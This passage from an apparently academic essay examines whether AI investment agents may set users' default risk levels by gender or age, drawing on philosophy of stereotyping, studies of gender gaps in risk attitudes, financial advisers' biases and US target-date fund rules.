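This affects how much weight an answer should reasonably get. In the formula from the previous section, a first answer counts for half of the setting, for both Ana and Leo. Half seems fair if the answer is a hasty tap on a slider. But Ana may have thought carefully and mean her 7 as an instruction. In that case the agent has no hidden risk attitude to estimate, and it overrules her by choosing 5.5. Developers who treat every answer as a noisy measurement will miss this difference. They can easily respect it by showing Ana the setting and letting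 her correct it.

The agency condition is easier for the developer to meet. In Beeghly's example, someone at a party expects a woman to pick up a baby. If they expect this because they think biology compels women to love babies, they disparage her capacity to choose, even if she does love babies. If they expect it only because women tend to do it, they leave the choice with her. A developer who starts Ana's risk setting low because women's answers average lower also leaves the choice with her. Discounting women's bold answers more heavily than men's, on the theory that women cannot really mean them, would be closer to disparagement.

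Eidelson also allows for disrespect that depends on convention. Raising a middle finger, for example, is offensive because people regard it as offensive. Two apps could therefore give women the same starting point but insult them to different degrees. An app that labeled women's starting portfolio "gentle" and men's "growth" would offend many women, even if users could change either portfolio by answering one question.

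In Beeghly's main counterexample, Bigot, a man on a bus passes a crowd of gay-rights protesters outside Dewey's and thinks of them as degenerates. He wrongs them, as almost every theory of stereotyping implies. Yet he cannot get off the bus to learn about their lives, so he has no reasonable access to the evidence that the character condition covers. He may also meet the agency condition, because he thinks the protesters have freely chosen to live badly. Under Eidelson's test, he has treated them as individuals. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition has the same problem, because the more sheltered and indoctrinated the man is, the less available information he ignores.

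Eidelson can fairly reply that he never meant to explain all wrongful discrimination in this way. In his wider theory, discrimination can also be wrong because it does harm or is disrespectful in some other way. But this means his conditions can't be used as a checklist, because a developer could satisfy both and still wrong Ana.

### Agency, and the power to show who one is

Munch and Knudsen think Eidelson is wrong to tie treating people as individuals to respecting their autonomy. Locking a man up violates his autonomy but doesn't obviously disregard his individuality. They also describe Mohsen, whose addiction has destroyed his capacity for autonomous choice. He applies for a job at a grocery store, and the manager turns him down because she has often watched him behave erratically. She has treated him as an individual by judging him on his own behavior, even though he has no autonomy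 left for her to respect.

According to the Agency Attunement Account, people ought to recognise one another appropriately as agents, beings whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do. On this account, group statistics are acceptable if they track agency. In one example, a father in an emergency room with a sick child grabs the first person he sees in a white coat. The correlation he relies on has a suitable explanation, because being a doctor leads people both to wear white coats and to help sick children. In another, Parker, a head of admissions, rejects Muhammad because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. Membership of a racial group does not in itself explain why anyone would commit a crime, so Parker's statistic is no guide to what Muhammad will do.

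When applied to risk attitudes, this test gives different results for age and gender. A woman of 64 who is about to stop working has a reason to avoid large losses, since she has little time to earn the money back, and many people her age choose safer investments for that reason. A statistic about age can therefore reflect people's decisions. Being a woman does not explain a cautious choice in that way. Gender might matter indirectly, for instance if women have lower incomes and can afford to lose less, but then the developer should ask about income. Membership of a mountaineering club might be better evidence than either age or gender, because people choose to join.

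A correlation can improve predictions even if nobody can explain it, and the arithmetic behind Ana's 5.5 is the same however the gap between the averages arose. But Munch and Knudsen cite an argument that our confidence in a prediction should depend on the underlying chances, which a bare statistic may not reflect. That argument has some practical force here, because the average for women in a national survey may not hold for women who have just installed a share-trading app. They have already shown something about themselves by installing it. A developer who doesn't know why the women in the survey were cautious has no good reason to expect the same of these women.

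The account also covers the opposite mistake, which other writers have neglected. Munch and Knudsen imagine a college that admits students in groups because they will study together. Muhammad and Jenny apply jointly, but Parker scores their CVs separately and ignores the letter they wrote together. He treats them only as individuals, although they applied as a pair. An investment agent could make the same mistake with a couple. Each partner might answer 7 individually, although they have agreed to take much less risk with the deposit on their house. Averaging their answers would give the wrong setting because it would ignore that joint decision.

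Munch and Knudsen regard failing to treat someone as an individual as a mistake about evidence, which need not wrong anybody. If Muhammad predicted from a stereotype about his race that he would commit a crime, he would be reasoning badly about himself, but it is doubtful that he would wrong anyone. Ana might make a similar mistake if the app told her that women like her usually prefer a certain portfolio and she concluded that she must prefer it too. Her later answers would then partly reflect the default, and the developer would mistake its influence for confirmation that the default was right.

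In *On public-identity disempowerment*, Valentini discusses people's power over how others see them. A person has this power if others would reliably form a reasonably accurate picture of what kind of person they are whenever they acted openly and without deceit. In Valentini's opening case, Al's community secretly believes that he is a Messiah. He is a good man and deserves their respect, but they would have respected him however he behaved. Marc, a biologist, earns a promotion and later discovers that the committee would have promoted him with a much weaker record, because his father is a famous scientist. Both men received what they deserved, but they lacked power over how others saw them, which is worth having.

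These cases suggest that a default can fail even the women it suits. A cautious woman loses nothing by being given a cautious setting. But if she learned that the agent would have given her the same setting whatever she had answered, she would have reason to feel that she had not been treated as an individual.

Ana has the power that Al lacked, because her answers change how the agent represents her. She has to give more answers than Leo to reach the same setting, but Valentini requires only reasonable accuracy and thinks people can have this power to different degrees, so Ana's loss is probably slight. Her loss would be severe if the agent never asked her anything.

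Valentini denies that statistical discrimination has to take this power away. Car insurers charge young men more, but they offer the price as a standard package, on the understanding that the statistics may be wrong about a particular driver. She contrasts them with a police officer who stopped a Black man jogging near Boston, pointed a gun at him and forced him to the ground, treating him as a criminal from the start. She also says that if insurers could track drivers' attitudes to risk at reasonable cost and without undue intrusion, they ought to base premiums on evidence about the individual. Most AI agents can already meet that condition by asking their users, so they can rely only briefly on the excuse she grants insurers.

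Her argument concerns appraisals of character, such as courage, kindness or dangerousness. "Risk-averse" neither praises nor blames, so the argument doesn't seem to apply to Ana's app setting as long as nobody else sees her number. But "risk-averse" can easily come to mean "timid", and once a company shows the number to its human advisers, it begins to affect what other people think of Ana.

### Why the complaint cannot stand alone

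Beeghly tests the theory that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails to treat people as individuals. Such a theory has to identify the wrongful cases and explain what is wrong with them. Beeghly concludes that no version works, because those that simply forbid judging people by group condemn the child in Help, and those that excuse the child also excuse the bigot.

One of Beeghly's attempted repairs is relevant to agents that learn. Under this repair, it may be acceptable to see someone as an example of a type, but not merely as one, where "merely" means that the view resists change over time. Ana's agent would easily meet this condition. Beeghly rejects the repair because the staff at Dewey's wronged their gay customers even if they would have been willing to think better of them after meeting them elsewhere. Someone who looks down on people because of a demeaning stereotype has already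 done something wrong, however open they are to correction. A developer therefore cannot defend a demeaning first screen by arguing that the agent will soon learn better.

Beeghly keeps the complaint that stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals, but she argues that it applies to only some wrongful stereotyping and always gets its force from another ethical objection, such as disrespect. In a 2025 book she develops a pluralist view, on which stereotyping can be wrong for different reasons in different cases. Munch and Knudsen likewise allow that misjudging people's agency may be unfair in one case, violate autonomy in another and be morally harmless in a third.

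If this is right, Ana can't just say that the developer failed to treat her as an individual. She also has to say that it was careless about her wishes, overruled her decision, insulted her or left her worse off. Each of these charges has a different remedy. Asking more questions, for example, would address carelessness but not an insult.

### Serving people and sorting them

Most of the cases in this literature involve sorting people. Parker has places to award, the police officer is looking for criminals, and the managers of Dewey's want to keep certain customers out. They form opinions about people for their own purposes or to protect others, and the person they misjudge loses a place, a meal or their safety. But an agent estimates Ana's risk attitude so that it can do what she wants. She wants the estimate to be right, and Leo loses nothing if she gets a setting of 7.

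Complaints about exclusion and suspicion are therefore much weaker against the agent. The complaint that someone has used a fact about Ana's group against her is also much weaker, at least while the developer aims only to match her wishes and she can change the result. A wrong guess that lasts until she first corrects it is a nuisance, like a shop assistant's wrong guess at her shoe size.

An agent that serves a person also lacks the best excuse for judging her by her group, which is that she has reason to lie about herself. Colleges cannot learn much by asking applicants whether they will commit crimes, and insurers cannot rely on drivers to admit that they are reckless, because applicants want a place and drivers want a low premium. Ana may not know her own attitude to risk, or may like to sound daring, but she has no such reason to mislead her own agent. Using the group average is therefore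 defensible until the agent can ask her, and hard to defend afterwards.

A company can serve Ana or sort her, depending on how it uses its estimate of her risk attitude. If it uses the estimate to decide which investments she may see, or passes it to an insurer, it is sorting her, and the older objections apply. The same is true if the company earns more from some settings than from others, because it then has its own reason to prefer one.

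The objection from paternalism applies even when the company's motives are good. One developer might start Ana at 4 because women often want less risk, which is a guess about her wishes. Another might choose the same number because they believe women are better off with less risk, which is a judgement about her interests that she never asked for. If Ana then answers 7, the first developer will raise her setting, while the second will add a warning, a delay or an upper limit. A limit on everyone's largest bets would be paternalistic but not sexist. If it applied only to women, it would imply that women, unlike men, cannot judge such risks for themselves, which is close to what Eidelson's agency condition forbids.

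A guess can also be demeaning when it is well meant. A waiter who hands the wine list to the man at the table without asking may be trying to serve both diners. Blum warns that flattering generalisations can carry unflattering ones. The image of Asian Americans as excellent students suggests that they are nerdy, and the image of Black Americans as good dancers goes back to a stereotype of slaves as carefree and unfit for serious work. Calling women prudent with money may similarly suggest that they lack nerve or should leave the decisions to somebody else.

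How much this harms Ana depends partly on whether she knows about the setting. If the agent starts her at 4 and immediately asks about her own attitude to risk, she loses very little. If it never asks and never shows her the setting, she may not know there is anything to correct, because the safer investments will look like ordinary good advice.

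## Women investors and their advisers

Ana's and Leo's settings differed because of an invented two-point gap between the averages for women and men. Researchers usually express such a gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people within each group vary, and call the result Cohen's d. In Ana's and Leo's groups the standard deviation is also two points, so d is 1. Studies of real men and women seldom find a gap that large. The better estimates run from just under 0.2 to a little over 0.5, depending mostly on how researchers measure risk attitude. Even at the top of that range, gender is a poor predictor of any one person's risk attitude.

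### What the gap means for one person

Suppose men's and women's risk attitudes follow bell curves of equal width, and the average man is d standard deviations more willing to take risks than the average woman. The chance that a randomly chosen man is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen woman is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. With equal numbers of men and women, gender explains d²/(d² + 4) of the variation in risk attitudes. The two curves share 2Φ(−d/2) of their area.

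| Gap (d) | Random man is bolder than random woman | Variation explained by gender | Overlap of the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 1% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 6% | 80% |
| 1 (Ana and Leo) | 76% | 20% | 62% |
| 2.6 (height) | 97% | 63% | 19% |

The economist Julie Nelson compares risk attitude with height. Most people know roughly how well gender predicts height, and it predicts risk attitude much less well. If the average man and woman differed in risk attitude by 0.2 standard deviations, a developer who assumed that every woman was more cautious than the median user and every man bolder would classify about 54 per cent of users correctly. With a gap of 0.5, the share would be about 60 per cent. *Gender and Risk-Taking*, a review in *Gender & Development* of a book by Nelson, likewise concludes that anyone who decides by gender is likely to be wrong almost half the time.

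With a gap of 0.2, the averages for Ana's and Leo's groups would be 4.8 and 5.2. After both answered 7, the agent would set Ana at 5.9 and Leo at 6.1, instead of 5.5 and 6.5. The average squared error after one answer would be 2.01 for a developer who ignored gender and 2.00 for one who used it. The error is about 4 before the first answer, so asking one question halves it, whereas knowing the user's gender reduces it by 1 per cent.

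A small average gap between men and women in risk tolerance is easier to notice at the extremes. With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, men make up about 60 per cent of the most risk-tolerant 5 per cent of the population, and with a gap of 0.5 they make up nearly three-quarters. People who judge from day traders and casino regulars will therefore see a much larger difference than exists among ordinary savers.

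### What the surveys found

The belief that women are more risk-averse than men rests largely on experiments with gambles. Eckel and Grossman's review, *Men, Women and Risk Aversion* (2008), found that women were more risk-averse in most of these studies, but that the results were less consistent when the gamble had a context, such as an investment or an insurance policy. But *Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (2025) summarises a 1997 experiment by Powell and Ansic in which women were less risk-seeking than men however the experimenters framed the task. Automated agents buy shares and book flights rather than take abstract gambles, so their designers should care most about the studies with a context.

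The largest survey, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), questioned representative samples totalling 80,000 people in 76 countries, whereas most laboratory studies use students. Participants made five hypothetical choices between a sure payment and an even chance of winning a fixed sum or nothing. They also rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, much as users would under the scheme that Clatterbuck and colleagues favour. After adjustment for age, country and self-rated maths ability, women were on average more risk-averse than men by a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. Women were more risk-averse in 95 per cent of the countries.

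The gender gap is widespread, but other facts about a person predict risk attitude as well or better. In the same data, people who rate their maths ability four points apart on an 11-point scale differ in risk attitude, on average, about as much as men and women do. The difference between 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds is about twice the gender gap. Country explains 9 per cent of the variation in risk attitude, and gender about 1 per cent. Most of the remaining variation is between people in the same country.

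Random measurement errors spread out the answers within each group, which makes any gap between the groups look smaller. Falk and colleagues mention that when people answer single questions of this kind twice, their answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting for that much noise would raise a gap of 0.2 standard deviations to about 0.27, and the chance that a random man is bolder than a random woman from 56 to about 58 per cent.

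*Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?* (Nelson, 2012) measured the size of the differences between men and women in 24 articles, which included surveys, lotteries and records of actual investments. Most of the articles had reported only whether a difference was statistically significant, and a large enough sample can make a trivial difference significant. The gap exceeded 0.5 standard deviations in only six articles and 1 in only two, and four articles contained significant results in which women took more risk. Nelson also calculated the share of women who could be paired with a man who had behaved in exactly the same way. It ranged from 60 to 98 per cent, and in most studies never fell below 80. The published version, Nelson (2015), drew on 35 works and again found overlaps generally above 80 per cent.

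Nelson accepts that average differences exist in some samples, but objects to summarizing them as "women are more risk averse than men". Psychologists have found that people readily agree that ducks lay eggs, although only fertile adult females do, and will then agree that a duck called Quacky lays eggs. Someone who reads that women are risk averse may likewise assume that the next woman they meet is risk averse.

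### Different tasks, different gaps

Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, suspected that the size of the gender gap depended on the test. Eckel and Grossman's review covered 16 studies. Few of the experimenters who had used the most popular test, designed by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, had published results by gender, so Filippin and Crosetto asked the experimenters for their data and assembled 54 published replications with about 7,000 participants.

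In the original Holt and Laury test of risk attitudes, people make ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last, and more cautious people switch to the riskier lottery later. Only five of the 54 studies that Filippin and Crosetto reviewed showed a significant difference between men and women. In 12 of the 54, men were more cautious on average, but never significantly so. When Filippin and Crosetto pooled the data, women made an average of 5.78 safe choices and men 5.46, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations.

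Two other tests produced an average gap of 0.55. One is an investment game in which people decide how much of a sum to stake on an even chance of getting back two and a half times the stake or nothing. The other is Eckel and Grossman's test, in which people pick one of five gambles, from a guaranteed $16 to an even chance of $48 or nothing. Both tests include a risk-free option and use even odds throughout. Filippin and Crosetto could not tell which of these features matters, but they ruled out greater noise in Holt and Laury's test as the explanation.

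This complicates the choice of a default. An agent deciding whether to leave money in cash or buy shares has a safe option, as in the investment game, so its designer has some reason to take the gap of 0.55 seriously. An agent choosing between a tight connection and a looser one is comparing two risky options, which is closer to Holt and Laury's test. A developer who reused the first agent's gender adjustment for the second could apply three times the correct amount.

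Published gaps may also be too large because journals prefer positive results. *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking*, a thesis from Charles University in Prague, pools 460 estimates from 52 studies and reports significant evidence of selective reporting. Another thesis from the same university, *Are Women More Risk-Averse than Men?* (2022), uses 147 estimates from 25 studies and reports no remaining gap after correcting for publication bias. That finding probably doesn't hold for the whole literature. Falk and colleagues measured risk attitude alongside five other traits in every country they surveyed and published all the results. Crosetto, Filippin and Haider (2014) found no sign of selective reporting in replications of Holt and Laury's test, perhaps because many of the experimenters were studying something else and had no stake in the answer. Both datasets still show a gap of nearly 0.2.

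### Which women

A developer who wanted to use women's average risk attitude would have to decide which women to average. Falk and Hermle (2018), in *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*, found larger gender gaps in richer and more equal countries. Dolan (2026), in *Sex differences in personality traits are shrinking among younger generations*, reported on a global analysis in which the gaps, including the one in willingness to take risks, were narrowing among the young. PsyPost's *Broad claims about gender and behavior fall apart* covers a study in which Black women, against the usual pattern, were as willing to take financial risks as Black men. An adjustment based on mostly white samples would make the agent needlessly cautious for Black women.

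Levy, Ru and Tymula (2024), in *The gender reference point gap*, propose that women tolerate less financial risk than men because they have lower reference points, the sums against which people judge gains and losses. If they are right, some of what looks like a fixed trait in women would change with what they are used to earning or owning. A promotion might then change a woman's risk attitude, while the agent kept using an average for women measured before the promotion.

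### Guessing a stranger's gamble

Experimenters have also tested how people use the stereotype. In 2002 Eckel and Grossman reported an experiment in which students chose one of the five gambles and then guessed which gamble each of the other participants had chosen, earning money for correct guesses. Women chose safer gambles on average, and guessers of both sexes expected them to (Eckel and Grossman 2008, *Forecasting risk attitudes*). The average guess reflected the average difference well, but only 27 per cent of individual guesses were right, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

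A guesser with perfect statistics might not have done much better. Suppose the five gambles were equally popular overall and the gap was 0.5. Someone who knew this, but knew only each person's gender, would make the most correct guesses by naming the safest gamble for every woman and the riskiest for every man. This strategy would also be right about 27 per cent of the time. It makes men and women look as different as the test allows, although most of them chose a different gamble from the one named. An agent that sorted users into five ready-made versions and aimed for the most correct placements could do the same, even with accurate data.

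Daruvala (2007), in *Gender, Risk and Stereotypes*, found that people's predictions of others' risk attitudes depended on both the gender of the person they were judging and their own attitude to risk. Guessers who relied on gender alone would agree about Ana, but if they also project their own attitudes, her result depends on who is guessing.

For an agent that can ask questions, the most important issue is whether information about an individual replaces a guess based on their group. In *An Experimental Test of the Persistence of Gender-Based Stereotypes*, Grossman and Lugovskyy (2011) let guessers see a person and gave them information about that person's own attitude to risk, but gender still influenced the guesses. Grossman (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Holding Fast*.

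Some persistence is reasonable, since the formula for Ana and Leo leaves half of the original difference after one answer. In a test with a gap of 0.55, that would be about a quarter of a standard deviation. A guesser goes wrong by keeping more of the difference than this, or by failing to reduce it as evidence accumulates. People are unlikely to do this arithmetic in their heads, but software can do it exactly if its developer starts from the right gap. A developer who started from a gap of 1 when the true gap was 0.2 would build in the same mistake people make.

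### What advisers do with the stereotype

Financial advisers can learn far more about a client than the guessers knew, yet some researchers have encouraged them to think in terms of gender. In *Will Women Be Women?*, Beckmann and Menkhoff (2008) asked fund managers in four countries how risk-averse they were in their professional decisions. Men and women differed significantly only in Italy, by about 0.4. As Nelson (2021) complains, Beckmann and Menkhoff claimed "a victory for gender difference" and suggested pairing female investors with female advisers. Nelson (2014) argues in *The power of stereotyping and confirmation bias to overwhelm* that economists who study gender and risk are prone to the same biases as everyone else.

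Pairing clients with advisers of the same gender would barely bring their risk attitudes closer. If the gender gap among clients and advisers were as large as among the Italian managers, a woman's risk attitude would differ by an average of 1.13 standard deviations from a randomly chosen female adviser's and 1.17 from a randomly chosen male adviser's. She may have other reasons to prefer a woman, such as being taken seriously.

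Roszkowski and Grable (2005), in *Gender Stereotypes in Advisors' Clinical Judgments of Financial Risk Tolerance*, compared advisers' estimates of their clients' risk tolerance with the clients' own scores on a questionnaire. The advisers tended to overestimate men's tolerance and underestimate women's. An adviser who relied on correct group averages would still misjudge individuals, but the errors would cancel out within each group. These errors did not, so the advisers imagined a larger gap between men and women than the questionnaire showed. The questionnaire is an imperfect standard, and advisers may learn things in conversation that it misses, but this would explain the result only if those things pointed to higher tolerance in men and lower tolerance in women.

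Misjudging a client's risk attitude matters only if it affects the client's portfolio, and often it may not. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice: Does One Size Fit All?*, studied the accounts of Canadian clients and their advisers. Clients' characteristics, including their stated risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial knowledge, explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in the share of their money in risky assets. Adding the identity of the adviser raised this to about 30 per cent. How advisers invested their own money was the best predictor of how they invested their clients' money.

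The advisers may have been projecting their own attitudes onto clients, as the guessers in Daruvala's study did, though they could also have sincerely believed that one portfolio was best for everybody. Either way, a Canadian client who wanted the right level of risk had more reason to worry about which adviser she got than about her gender. Clients paid about 2.5 per cent of their assets a year for a personal service but received little of the tailoring that might justify it.

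### Stereotypes about knowledge, and commissions

Advice to women can also be worse without being more cautious. In *Gender Differences in Financial Advice*, Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues examined the minutes of about 27,000 meetings between advisers and clients at a large German bank. Advisers recommended funds with higher running costs to women than to men, even after the researchers allowed for the funds' risk. Women were also less likely to get a rebate on the upfront fee for the same fund.

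Advisers' belief that women are cautious cannot easily explain why women would be charged more for the same risk. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues suggest that advisers stereotype women as knowing less about finance and so being less likely to object. They found that women with greater financial aptitude turned down recommendations more often, but men with greater aptitude did not. The pattern was stronger among male advisers. Women were also more likely to say they preferred to leave financial decisions to someone else, apparently without realising that this would cost them more. Women who prefer to delegate may be especially likely to want an AI agent, so its pricing matters as much to them as its risk setting.

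Advisers' incentives can distort advice even when stereotypes play no part. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) trained people to pose as clients with different existing portfolios and sent them to advisers in the Boston area. The advisers tended to encourage clients who were chasing funds that had recently done well, and often urged those who already held low-cost, well-diversified index funds to switch to actively managed funds with higher fees. The advice favoured the advisers' income whether or not the client was making a mistake.

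Stereotypes and incentives probably do the most harm when they occur together. In *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2024) sent men and women posing as clients to all 65 local advisory firms in Hong Kong. At financial planning firms, advisers were more likely to tell women than men to buy only individual securities or only local ones, which leaves an investor poorly diversified. Women who presented themselves as highly risk-tolerant or highly confident were among the most likely to receive this advice. The study found no such difference between men and women at securities firms.

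That result counts against the hope that individual information will cure stereotyping. These women, like Ana, told their advisers that they were bold. The advisers seem to have taken this as a sign that a bad product would be easy to sell, rather than discounting it and recommending something safe. Better ways of learning a client's attitude to risk help her only when whoever learns it wants to use it for her benefit.

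### Weighing the explanations

Accurate inference from a client's gender can justify a small difference in advice. Suppose that the share of their savings that clients want in stocks has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An adviser who knew only a client's gender could justifiably start with a share 4 points lower for women than for men if the gap between their averages were 0.2 standard deviations, or 10 points lower if it were 0.5. But the errors that Roszkowski and Grable found can't be justified this way, because the advisers misjudged women and men in opposite directions on average. Nor can higher fees for funds of equal risk.

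Differences in wealth or knowledge are a more serious alternative explanation. Women often have less money to fall back on, and an adviser may reasonably recommend less risk to someone who could not afford a loss, even if she is willing to take the risk. But this is a reason to look at her savings and income, which advisers normally ask about anyway. Wealth also cannot explain the Hong Kong results, because the researchers had trained the men and women to present comparable profiles. Knowledge does play a part at the German bank, as the behaviour of the more capable women suggests. Even there, a client's lack of knowledge explains how an adviser can recommend a more expensive fund without being challenged, but not why the fund would suit her.

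An exaggerated stereotype best explains the misjudged questionnaires, while sales incentives best explain the Boston visits. Both are needed to explain the German and Hong Kong results, since incentives alone would lead advisers to overcharge everyone equally. None of these studies supports the idea that advisers have usefully matched women's portfolios to women's real attitudes, so developers have little basis for defending demographic defaults by pointing to professional practice.

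### When advice creates the gap

Advice can also produce the evidence that seems to justify it. Several of the articles that Nelson reanalysed measured risk attitude by what people owned, such as the percentage of their retirement savings in stocks. If advisers steer women towards safer funds, women will hold safer funds, and a researcher may conclude that they prefer them. Records of holdings are also attractive to developers because they are plentiful and don't require a questionnaire.

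Suppose men and women would both hold 60 per cent of their savings in stocks without advice. Advisers recommend 50 per cent to women, and half of the women accept while the others insist on 60. Women's holdings then average 55 per cent. A developer who uses these records to set an investment app's defaults starts every woman at 55. If half of them notice and raise it to 60, the new average is 57.5, and the developer's next update will start women there. The gap between women's default and their preference halves with each round, from 5 points to 2.5 and then 1.25. But if the app never shows users the setting, nobody corrects it, the gap stays at 5 points indefinitely, and women keep missing any growth the additional stocks would have brought.

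Advice cannot have caused every measured gap. Participants in Holt and Laury's test had no adviser, and men and women still differed by 0.17. Barber and Odean's 2001 study of about 38,000 households used accounts at a discount broker, where customers chose their own shares. In Nelson's reanalysis, differences in how risky those holdings were ranged from 0.26 in the expected direction to 0.09 in the opposite one. If the gap in holdings is much larger than this, a developer should suspect that somebody other than the investors caused part of it. To check, the developer could ask new users how much they want in stocks before showing them any recommendation, then compare their answers with the portfolios that earlier advisers gave them.

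## Retirement defaults set by age, and who bears their errors

A financial adviser can ask a client what she wants, but in most American workplace pensions, a worker who gives no instructions gets a portfolio based on age alone. The usual default is a target-date fund, a mix of stocks and bonds named after the year in which the worker is likely to retire. The fund's manager lowers the share of stocks as that year approaches, perhaps from 90 per cent for workers in their twenties to 50 per cent for those about to retire. Everyone in the same fund has the same share of stocks, however much or little a market fall would worry them.

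### The 2007 rule and the workers who stay

Companies have offered target-date funds since 1994, but at first few employers made them the default. When the Department of Labor proposed new rules for defaults in 2006, it noted that employers who enrolled workers automatically often put the money into products with little risk of loss, such as money market funds. Under the final 2007 rule, an employer is not liable for losses on an approved type of default. The employer must still choose the fund prudently, notify workers in advance and let them move their money at least once every three months.

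The regulation, as published by the Department of Labor (2010), lets managers base the share of stocks on a worker's age, retirement date or life expectancy. They must make the portfolio more conservative as the worker gets older. Their decisions "are not required to take into account risk tolerances, investments or other preferences" of the individual. A manager may consider a worker's attitude to risk, but the employer has the same legal protection if the manager ignores it. The employer may instead choose a balanced fund, which has one mix of investments for the whole workforce, and its manager doesn't have to consider the individual's age either.

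Department of Labor officials explained these choices in *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007). They understood that age might be the only thing an employer knew about its workers, and they did not require anyone to ask workers about risk. One commenter asked whether young workers could start in a fund with no bonds. The officials refused, saying that such a fund might suit someone who chose it but that a default should preserve some capital. Many other commenters wanted to keep very safe funds as a permanent default, partly because workers who saw losses might stop saving. The officials allowed such funds only for a worker's first 120 days.

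In 2005 only 2 per cent of savers in plans run by the investment company Vanguard had all their money in a single target-date fund. By the end of 2025 the figure was 61 per cent, according to Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026). Among plans that had named an approved default, 98 per cent had chosen a target-date fund. Only 1 per cent of savers with a single target-date fund made any trade during 2025.

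Savers also tend to stay put over longer periods. Holden, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at 401(k) Plan Target Date Fund Investors’ Account Balance*, followed about 700,000 savers who had all their pension money in target-date funds at the end of 2016 and kept their accounts until the end of 2022. At every year-end in between, 85 per cent were still fully invested in such funds. The figure leaves out anyone who had already left these funds by the end of 2016. It also misses switches between target-date funds, so a cautious 40-year-old who moved into the fund meant for 60-year-olds would count as having stayed.

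The small number of departures does not prove that the default suits people, because the records do not separate workers who stayed because they had chosen the fund from those who never opened the letter about it. The choices of people who left are more informative. Among savers in their sixties who moved away from target-date funds, 47 per cent raised their share of stocks by 20 per cent or more, while 32 per cent cut it by at least as much. Some may have been balancing investments they held elsewhere. But if most of them were adjusting the risk to their own wishes, the fund held too little in stocks for some people of that age and too much for others, so no single share could have suited them all.

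An assessment of the default should also consider what workers did before it became common. In 2005, 13 per cent of savers in Vanguard's plans held no stocks, and 18 per cent had a large part of their savings in their employer's shares, so they could lose their job and their pension together. By 2025 both figures had fallen to 2 per cent. Vanguard sells target-date funds and so has an interest in this comparison, but probably few workers in 2005 had carefully chosen to make their retirement depend so heavily on their employer.

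### Time left to save is not an attitude to risk

Holding a smaller share of savings in stocks with age can make sense even if attitudes to risk never change. Suppose a 30-year-old has saved 20,000 and will save another 300,000 from her wages, while a 60-year-old has saved 300,000 and will save another 20,000. Each has 320,000 in total, counting future savings, and wants 40 per cent of that, or 128,000, in stocks. The younger woman falls short of this amount even with her whole account in stocks, while the older woman reaches it with 43 per cent of hers. Their shares differ because more of the younger woman's wealth is in future savings, which the example treats as safe. The argument is weaker for someone whose wages rise and fall with the stock market.

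Young people's future wages are a better reason for them to hold stocks than the more popular argument that good and bad luck even out if a saver waits long enough. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse it once but accept it 100 times. The bet is worth $125 a toss on average (they mistakenly give $250), and 100 tosses would lose money overall only about 7 per cent of the time. But the stake in each toss is fixed, whereas a saver who stays in stocks risks the whole balance again every year, so gains and losses multiply. Over 30 years, the final sum becomes less predictable even though the average annual return becomes more so.

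A manager might also lower the share of stocks because older people tend to dislike risk. In the survey by Falk and colleagues, 60-year-olds were on average nearly 0.4 standard deviations less willing to take risks than 30-year-olds. Even so, a randomly chosen 60-year-old would be more willing than a randomly chosen 30-year-old about four times in ten. A manager who relied on the average would be guessing people's temperament from their age, which is open to the same objections as guessing it from their gender.

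To see which reason applies, suppose the manager learns that a 60-year-old plans to work until 75 or already has a guaranteed pension. Either fact weakens the case based on time but doesn't change the guess about temperament. The regulation's three measures (age, retirement date and life expectancy) all concern time. Life expectancy can even conflict with average risk attitudes. Women live longer than men on average, so a fund that used separate life expectancies for men and women would give a 60-year-old woman more stocks than a man her age, while adjusting for average attitudes would give her fewer.

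A developer who used both reasons could easily count the same fact twice. A 60-year-old who says in a survey that she avoids risk may be thinking of how soon she will need the money. If an agent reduces her stock holdings because retirement is near, and again because people her age report caution, it has reduced them twice for the same reason. The developer can avoid this by having the agent ask when she will need the money and, separately, how she feels about losses.

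Age has another advantage over gender as a basis for a default. A worker who stays in the plan for a whole career gets every age's setting in turn, so a low share of stocks at 60 does not single anyone out for life. However, this does not help a risk-tolerant worker, for whom the fund may be too cautious throughout their career.

### Which mistake is worse

Two 40-year-olds with the same savings and plans may want different amounts of risk, and a fund manager who knows only their age cannot tell them apart. If the manager has to be wrong about one of them, it matters whether too much risk is worse than too little.

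Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends the Risk Principle. Under this principle, someone choosing for another person should assume that the person has the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason, but should use the person's real attitude if they know it is different. In the terms of *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, the chooser defers to a known attitude and must apply a particular one when it is unknown.

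Buchak's main example is a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver would need every passenger's permission to drive them in that car, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to leave on time without working belts. Buchak thinks this shows that caution is the choice nobody can blame us for. She admits that she does not know why the asymmetry exists, since decision theory does not obviously suggest one.

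The principle allows a risk if the possible gain is large enough. Buchak's rough limit, which she calls very speculative, gives the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much weight as the better half. If small sums of money stand in for utilities, an agent at this limit would risk $56 on a fair coin flip only if it could win at least $280. In Cohen and Einav's data, a driver with average risk aversion would have taken the same risk to win $100. An agent at Buchak's limit would be far more cautious than most of its users.

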